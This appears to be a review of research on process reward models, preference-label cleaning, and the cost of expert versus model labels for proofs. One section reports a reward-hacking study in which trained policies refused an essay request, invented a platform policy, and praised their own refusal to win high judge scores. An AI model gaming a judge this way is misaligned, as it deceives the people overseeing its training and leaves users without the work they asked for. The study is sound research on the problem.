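*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to correct Monte Carlo labels without help from a larger model. Comparing these labels with human ones showed that the errors depended on how often the model could solve the problem from scratch. Models tended to place the first error too early on problems they rarely solved. On problems they usually solved, the stronger models tended to place it too late, because they corrected the mistake as they continued the solution.

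The researchers therefore labelled steps only for problems the model usually solved, and softened the labels on the steps just before the apparent error. A 1.5-billion-parameter model generated the first 101,000 samples, and the reward model trained on them scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. With 197,000 samples from three models, the score rose to 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a reward model trained on PRM800K.

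That result slightly overstates how well the method works. The model trained on the larger SCAN dataset scored 12.7 points higher than the model trained on human labels on GSM8K and 2.7 points higher on MATH, but about the same on Omni-MATH and 4.8 points lower on OlympiadBench. On the last two sets, which are harder, it accepted only about half of the correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted more than 85%. SCAN might suit someone filtering out bad solutions to easy problems, but the human labels were at least as good for olympiad problems.

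*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) points to low agreement between human annotators on step labels, and instead labels steps with software that checks formal logic and proofs. Reward models trained on these labels also improved on informal reasoning, although the software can't check informal steps.

#### Filtering by step or by answer

Existing step labels can also be used to filter training data written by a model. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compared two rules for filtering a model's written checks of solutions. The first kept a check only if its verdicts on the steps matched trusted step labels, which left 65,000 checks. The second kept any check that correctly judged whether the final answer was right, which left 128,000. Training on the smaller set produced a substantially better verifier. The second rule evidently kept many checks that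 had misjudged the steps.

### Training a model to please the judge

ProcessBench uses existing texts. If a reward model's scores guide further training, however, the model being trained, called the policy, can learn to produce new kinds of text that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard in place of human labellers. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned from about 164,000 examples to predict its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score straight away. Others first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained further on the accuracy of their scores. The researchers then trained policies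 against each small judge and had the gold judge score the resulting policies.

The table shows how closely some of the small judges agreed with the gold judge, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and here 100 means perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What the gold judge made of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Scores rose, then fell sharply |
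| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Scores rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, without the gold judge's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Much the same |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

Nearly all the policies eventually scored close to the maximum from the judge that trained them, but only the judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge also scored highly. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict this. The third and fourth judges in the table had almost the same agreement but led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement did not produce a policy that the gold judge scored highly.

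This is not a strong argument for distilling a teacher's reasoning as well as its verdicts, because the highest-scoring policies had stopped answering questions. When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same trick in over 100 examples. Asked for an essay on which habits a person should change to succeed, the policy refused, citing a platform policy. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a platform policy that banned the request. The gold judge gave such texts high scores. The judge's instructions already included a warning against manipulation, and several attempts to improve them failed.

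The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which compared answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. A policy trained on pairwise comparisons used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

The gains in the policies the researchers examined therefore came from producing text that judges score highly. The other two base models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so training may not always lead to this behavior. The researchers also didn't ask people to rate the outputs, though these wouldn't have satisfied anyone who wanted an essay.

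The small judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning probably share its weaknesses, so a policy that fooled one of them would also fool the gold judge. The score-only judges had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them. If so, distilling the teacher more faithfully makes the resulting flaws harder to detect with the same teacher. The experiment used general instructions, but a proof grader that accepts a confident note saying "this step has been verified" would have a similar weakness.

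### How much work goes into a human label

The human labels in these experiments can range from quick opinions to judgments made after an hour of checking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how much the way people check labels matters for general preference data. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks and added preference pairs that people had checked in three different ways.

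| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for judging it | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a detailed protocol | +3.2 |

The annotators worked on a different set of pairs each time, and models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so unaided human opinions may have produced no gain. The full protocol made a clear difference. It required annotators to look up factual claims and to have a language model run any code, and a language model had drafted the guidance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call the labels human because the annotators were responsible for the final decision.

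In a separate experiment, the researchers compared human checking with model checking. Several strong models judged each pair repeatedly, and the researchers combined the votes within and across models. Model checking raised the reward model's score by 0.1, compared with 2.3 for human checking. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled added about 0.9 over unaided model labels.

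The paper concludes that human curation is crucial, and it evidently was for the model judges used in 2025. But the people could search the web and run code, while the models apparently voted on the text alone. With less help, people had hardly done better than that 0.1. A fairer comparison would give the model judges the same tools, which current models can use. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment is better evidence for checking facts and code than for using people.

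### Removing or reversing doubtful labels

If a judge or filter flags a label as doubtful, researchers can drop the pair or reverse the label. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. They trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then used another reward model to score the results.

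Five of the methods came in both versions, which makes 20 direct comparisons. Removing pairs did better in 16 of them. The best method took a vote among six public reward models and removed every pair whose label the majority rejected. It had the highest average reward on all four datasets, ahead of a single GPT-4o judge.

Reversing a label helps only if the opposite label is right. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the rejected pairs in one dataset and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. For such prompts, neither answer is really better.

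Yet reversing labels worked well for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Its curation process discarded 14 million pairs, and adding pairs from this pool with their labels reversed raised the 8B model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The results may differ because the processes are not equally reliable at picking out wrong labels. Reversing a set of doubtful labels makes 90% of them right if 90% were wrong, but only 60% right if 60% were wrong, which makes for poor training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used a reward model trained on human-verified pairs to help with the selection, so their doubtful labels may have been wrong more often.

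Two experts could label a sample of the doubtful pairs of proofs to help decide whether to reverse the labels on the rest or remove those pairs. If the experts nearly always choose the proof that the original label rejected, reversing the remaining labels is reasonable. If they often call both proofs equally bad, it is better to remove the pairs.

### What a trained model's score says about its labels

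Yeh and Li note that their benchmark can't show how many bad labels a method finds or how many good ones it throws away. Nobody knows which labels are bad, and the trained model's performance doesn't reveal it.

In one of their experiments, training on the original labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave an average reward of 6.3. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered it to 3.3, while removing every pair that a majority rejected, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.5. The drop suggests that the unanimously rejected labels were good, but then it is strange that removing even more pairs helped. Something other than label accuracy must account for part of this, perhaps variation between training runs.

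The training algorithm can matter as much as the labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced 50,000 original labels with ones that a small classifier predicted from a language model's internal activity. When people compared the resulting models, they preferred the one trained on predicted labels when the algorithm was IPO, but the one trained on original labels when it was DPO. The labels were equally accurate in both cases, so neither result alone could have shown which set was better.

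More accurate labels can even train a worse model. Suppose 20% of the labels in one dataset are wrong at random. A clearly better proof still wins 80% of its comparisons, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the best-fitting gap in scores is

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4

The gap has the right sign but is smaller than it should be. In a second dataset, only 10% of the labels are wrong, but every wrong label favors a fluent proof with a missing assumption, so a model trained on these labels learns to prefer such proofs. It would score higher on an ordinary test than a model trained on the first dataset, but lower on a test for missing assumptions.

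A reward model can learn a bias even from perfectly accurate labels. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on GPT-4o's choices between answers from models of different families and sizes, then tested it on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers separately from their content. The reward model was right on 92% of the pairs where style favoured the better answer, but on only 14% of those where style favoured the worse one, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

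The student relied on style much more than its teacher did. If the better answer in the training pairs was usually longer or more neatly formatted, the student could match most of the labels by looking at the format, even if every label was correct. When the teacher instead made small corrections to the worse answer, so that the two texts differed in little else, and also supplied scores, the student's accuracy on those pairs rose to 32%. That is still worse than guessing, but the improvement came partly from changing the texts, which checking the original labels would not have suggested.

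## What each label costs and how the two are combined

According to published figures, a distilled label costs about five cents and an expert preference label costs roughly $8 or more. Some expert labels take hours, so the price difference can be much larger.

### The reported costs

Zhang, Li and colleagues estimate that TRM-Preference, their dataset of reasoning-trace comparisons, cost about $5,000. They spent this on just under 12 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from DeepSeek-V3.2, the teacher judge. Drawing diagrams of about 180,000 traces took 5.4 billion tokens, and comparing about 130,000 pairs took 3.6 billion. Filtering removed a fifth of the pairs and left 103,000, which raised the cost per pair by only about a cent, to about 5 cents.

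The estimate may be slightly low. It assumes four verdicts per pair on each criterion, but the paper's description of the method gives six, three in each order, which would raise the price to just under 6 cents. The estimate also leaves out the cost of writing the traces. Seven open models wrote four traces for every problem, or about 1.8 million in total.

Hwang and colleagues paid their experts $31 an hour on average, and ranking three research reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Each ranking therefore cost $23 to $26, or about $8 for each of its three pairs. The study's 400 rankings took at least 300 hours and cost about $10,000 for 600 pairs, twice the price of TRM-Preference.

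Yang, Chen and colleagues value the lawyers' time in *JudgmentBench* at about $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 for those who came through a data company. This is not the amount spent, because much of the work was unpaid. The lawyers made 1,530 pairwise choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores, so the average judgment took about $16 worth of their time. Choices took less than half as long as rubric scores, so if the mix of lawyers was similar for both tasks, a choice took at most about $10.50 worth.

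The cost of grading proofs varies most. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who built *ProofVerifier*, timed undergraduates grading 864 proofs to estimate the price of labelling by hand. With at least two graders for each proof, this took 90 hours in total, or about six minutes per proof. That is quick for olympiad mathematics, perhaps because the set had 48 proofs of each problem, so the graders had to understand each problem only once. Pandit and colleagues needed over 500 hours for 200 solutions because every step needed its own reviewed label.

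| Label | Reported total | Cost of one label |
|---|---|---|
| Model's preference between reasoning traces (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | $5,000 for 103,000 kept pairs | $0.05 |
| Expert's preference between research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | 45–50 minutes at $31 an hour for three pairs | About $8 |
| Lawyer's preference between legal answers (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | $48,500 for 3,069 judgments of two kinds | At most about $10.50 |
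| Undergraduates' verdict on a proof (Yang, Wang and colleagues) | 90 hours for 864 proofs | 6 minutes |
| Reviewed labels for every step of a solution (Pandit and colleagues) | Over 500 hours for 200 solutions | 2.5 hours |

The table can't show which labels are the best value because the tasks differ too much. For example, one label may be a verdict on a whole proof, while another is a reviewed verdict on each of its steps.

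Yang, Wang and colleagues also report that their audit took under 100 hours, while labelling all their training proofs by hand would have taken at least 1,200. The second figure assumes 50 hours per thousand proofs, about half of what they measured, and even for all 20,904 proofs the assumed rate gives only 1,045 hours. Only 15,076 of the proofs needed model labels. Labelling those by hand would take about 750 hours at the assumed rate and 1,570 at the measured one. The audit therefore cut the work by a factor of at least 7 and perhaps 16, while they claim a factor of 12.

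### The price of a correct label

Accounting for errors in cheap labels adds little to their cost. Even if experts endorsed only three quarters of the pairs in TRM-Preference, each endorsed pair would cost under 7 cents. The adjustment can be much larger for expert labels. By the earlier calculation, reaching 93% accuracy takes a majority vote among 17 lawyers, which costs almost $180 per pair at $10.50 a choice.

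Comparing whole systems takes more labels when the labels are inaccurate. If a judge is right with probability p, detecting a small lead takes about 1/(2p − 1)² times as many questions as with a perfect judge. This is 2.8 times as many at 80% accuracy and about six times as many at 70%, the accuracy in the earlier example. At five cents a label, the six labels needed in place of each perfect one still cost only 30 cents.

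The main reason to pay experts to compare systems is that models make biased mistakes as well as random ones. A modest number of expert labels is enough to measure that bias and correct for it.

### Correcting an average

Suppose a team wants to know what share of 10,000 model-written proofs experts would pass. A model judge grades all of them and passes 48%. Experts then grade 200 proofs chosen at random and pass 36%, while the judge passed 46% of the same 200. The judge seems to be 10 points too generous, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 38%. In general,

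estimate = average model label on all items + average of (expert label − model label) on the doubly labelled items

This is the basic form of prediction-powered estimation. It removes the judge's bias on average, however large the bias is, as long as the experts grade a random sample. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so it is more useful for running a leaderboard than for collecting training data.

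With a poor judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A weight w prevents this:

estimate = average expert label on the sample + w × (average model label on all items − average model label on the sample)

Setting w to 0 ignores the model labels, and setting it to 1 gives the simpler formula above. With n expert labels and a practically unlimited number of model labels, the variance of the estimate is Var(expert − w × model) / n. The w that minimizes this variance is the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the model label. With that w, the variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between expert and model labels.

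When both labellers pass half of the proofs, ρ is twice their agreement rate minus 1. At 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6 and the variance falls to 64% of its value with expert labels alone, so 100 expert labels combined with distilled labels give the same precision as about 156 expert labels alone (100 / 0.64).

| Agreement between judge and expert | ρ | What 100 expert labels are worth with w = 1 | With the best w |
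|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.4 | 83 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 125 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 250 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 500 | 526 |

At 70% agreement, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The weight matters much less for a good judge.

Grayzel's panel of three proof graders is a realistic example. Under the unanimity rule, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.73 with the experts', so combining them with 100 expert verdicts would give about the same precision as 212 expert verdicts alone. This would substantially reduce the number of expert labels needed, but the size of the expert sample still limits precision. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many expert labels, even with unlimited model labels.

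### Why strong systems are harder to evaluate cheaply

The saving is smaller when the system under evaluation rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 proofs right, and a judge rejects all 10 bad proofs along with 15 good ones. The judge is right 85% of the time, but 15 of its 25 rejections are wrong. ρ² is then only 1/3, so combining 100 expert labels with the judge's labels gives an estimate as precise as 150 expert labels would give alone.

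A general limit follows from counting four kinds of verdict. Let a be the number of good proofs the judge passes, b the good proofs it rejects, c the bad proofs it rejects and d the bad proofs it passes. Then

ρ² = (ac − bd)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + d)(b + c))

If the judge's verdicts are positively correlated with the truth, ac is larger than bd, so dropping bd cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The right-hand side then becomes the product of a/(a + b), a/(a + d), c/(c + d) and c/(b + c). Each factor is at most 1, so ρ² is at most c/(b + c), the share of the judge's rejections that are right.

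Suppose the judge is right no more often than the system it grades. The judge is right on a + c proofs and the system on a + b, so c is at most b. Then at most half of the judge's rejections are right, so ρ² is at most 1/2 and the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

The result assumes that experts grade a random sample, that their verdicts are correct, and that the estimate uses only the judge's pass/fail verdicts. A judge that also gives useful confidence scores could save more. In other words, the condition is that the judge is no more accurate than a rule that passes every proof. If most of the proofs are bad, the same argument works with a rule that fails every proof. The limit applied to GPT-4.1 on the test proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, where failing everything would have been right more often. GPT-5 was much more accurate than that rule, so the limit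 did not apply to it. However, the limit would apply to a judge with GPT-5's accuracy of 89.3% if it graded a system that got 95% of its proofs right.

### Correcting a ranking

Expert labels can also correct a whole ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, combine many model judges with a small number of human choices. They give each system a score from each judge, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and add a term for the judge's response to order:

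log-odds that judge k prefers system i to system j = s_ki − s_kj ± b_k

The sign is plus when i's answer comes first and minus when it comes second, so b_k captures the judge's position bias. In its main form, DIAL then extracts one set of scores that the judges largely share and uses the human choices to estimate how strongly people's preferences follow these scores.

This leaves much less to estimate from the human labels. Ranking 20 systems from human choices alone requires estimating 19 numbers, because only differences between scores matter. If the judges' shared scores are correct except for their scale, only that one number has to be estimated. The expected excess error in predicting human choices is then about 1/(2n) with n human labels, compared with 19/(2n) without the judges.

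In a simulation with ten systems and at most 200 human labels, using the judges' shared scores cut this excess error by a factor of 8 to 14. Kendall's tau with the true ranking rose from 0.75 to 0.98. This was a favourable test, because the simulated people's preferences followed the judges' shared scores exactly. On real Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 chat models, it took at least 800 human labels to get a usable ranking in every random split of the data from those labels alone, while DIAL ranked the models well with fewer.

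If people's preferences differ from anything the judges share, a ranking tied to the judges will have some error that more human labels can't remove. Cai and colleagues calculate when relying on the judges stops being worthwhile. For 20 systems, the judges help as long as the number of human labels times this excess error is below (20 − 2)/2 = 9. If the excess error is 0.01, they help up to about 900 human labels. An adaptive version of DIAL shifts weight to the human labels when they seem to predict people's choices better.

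The mismatch can be large. On Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English, a statistical test rejected the judges' overall consensus as a model of human preferences in every split where the test could be run. When Cai and colleagues estimated the consensus from those prompts alone, the test no longer rejected it. Specialist reports could differ from ordinary chat answers in the same way, and DIAL has been tested only on short answers.

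### Choosing what experts see

Unlike DIAL, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects what people should judge, here from a set of university-level proofs. The model Intern-S2-Preview-35B judged each proof several times, and the proofs on which its verdicts varied went to experts with PhD-level training. The team used about 2,000 expert annotations to train a verifier, which they tested on 94 other proofs.

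| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra expert labels | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With extra expert labels on uncertain proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Also with about 1,200 repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Also accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass it | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The extra expert labels lowered it slightly, because the uncertain proofs were mostly wrong and the verifier learned to reject too much. The test had only 94 proofs, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The much larger improvement came after models repaired flawed proofs using the experts' suggested corrections. Stronger models checked the repairs, and the team added the ones that passed to the training data as examples of correct proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on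 the same test.

The experiment gives good reason to use experts' corrections as well as their verdicts. It doesn't measure how much expert time the selection saved, because Kong and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same number of randomly chosen proofs. Selecting by uncertainty also means that experts never see an invalid proof that the model accepts every time. This model accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in the benchmark, so experts should also see a random sample of the proofs it judges the same way every time.

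Another approach is to decide which model labels are safe to accept. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, do this by limiting the expected error rate. Their method needs a measure of the model's uncertainty about each label and a small random sample with known answers.

Suppose 20% of the labels in the sample are wrong. About 2,000 of 10,000 other labels should then be wrong. If one in ten of the mistakes in the sample falls below some uncertainty level, about 200 of those 2,000 mistakes should also fall below it. If 6,000 of the 10,000 labels fall below that level, about 3.3% of the 6,000 should be wrong. The method accepts as many labels as it can while keeping this estimate within the target, with small adjustments that make the guarantee exact.

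The guarantee holds only if the sample and the remaining items come from the same source. It also holds only on average, so a single batch can exceed the target. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.72% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.32% for an existing method. On another set, the method kept 95% of the correct answers, while the best alternative kept 43%.

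These answers could be checked against a key. A proof judge may be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and then the method accepts very few labels. In the earlier example, a judge is right on 80% of pairs and always falls for a trap on another 10%. Even if filtering by the judge's uncertainty removed every other mistake, 10 wrong labels would remain with 80 right ones out of every 100 pairs, an error rate of 11%. No useful set of labels would meet a 5% target. Huang and colleagues suggest sending the labels that the method doesn't accept to people or stronger models.

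In Grayzel's data, choosing which proofs experts check helps more with correcting individual labels than with estimating the overall pass rate. An expert correcting labels would find between four and five times as many mistakes per proof where the votes were split as where they were unanimous. For estimating the pass rate, the best plan would give 39% of the expert checks to proofs with split votes, which make up 23% of all proofs. This would improve the estimate only as much as adding about 15% more expert labels to a random check.

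### A budget for 10,000 proofs

Suppose a team needs pass/fail labels for 10,000 olympiad proofs. An expert takes ten minutes per proof at $60 an hour, so each check costs $10. A panel of three models costs 5 cents per proof and performs as Grayzel's panel did, agreeing unanimously on 76.7% of the proofs. The team uses the panel's majority verdict for any proof an expert hasn't graded. A label counts as wrong if an expert would overturn it.

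| Design | Expert checks | Total cost | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts grade every proof | 10,000 | $100,000 | None, by definition |
| The panel grades every proof, and experts check 400 at random | 400 | $4,500 | About 1,300 |
| The panel grades every proof, and experts check all split votes and 400 random unanimous ones | 2,730 | $27,800 | About 540 |

Real experts also make mistakes, so paying $100,000 would not buy 10,000 correct labels.

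By combining the 400 expert verdicts with the panel's labels, the team could estimate the overall pass rate to within about 3.3 percentage points for $4,500. Experts alone would have to check about 800 proofs for the same precision, which would cost $8,000. However, 13% of the individual labels are wrong, so using them as training data is risky.

Sending the split votes to experts costs $23,300 more and removes over half of the remaining mistakes, at about $29 per mistake found. The unanimous passes would be the next place to look, since 14.5% of them are wrong and finding each mistake would cost $69. Finding each mistake among the unanimous fails would cost about $380, so checking a random sample is enough unless nearly every label has to be right.

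These totals depend mostly on the experts' time. If each check took 2.5 hours, as in *Hard2Verify*, the three designs would cost about $1.5 million, $60,000 and $410,000. A panel that cost ten times as much would add only $4,500 to either of the designs that use it. The panel would probably also make more unanimous mistakes on harder proofs. Before choosing a design, the team could have experts grade 200 random proofs without seeing the panel's verdicts, to measure the time per proof and the panel's error rate.
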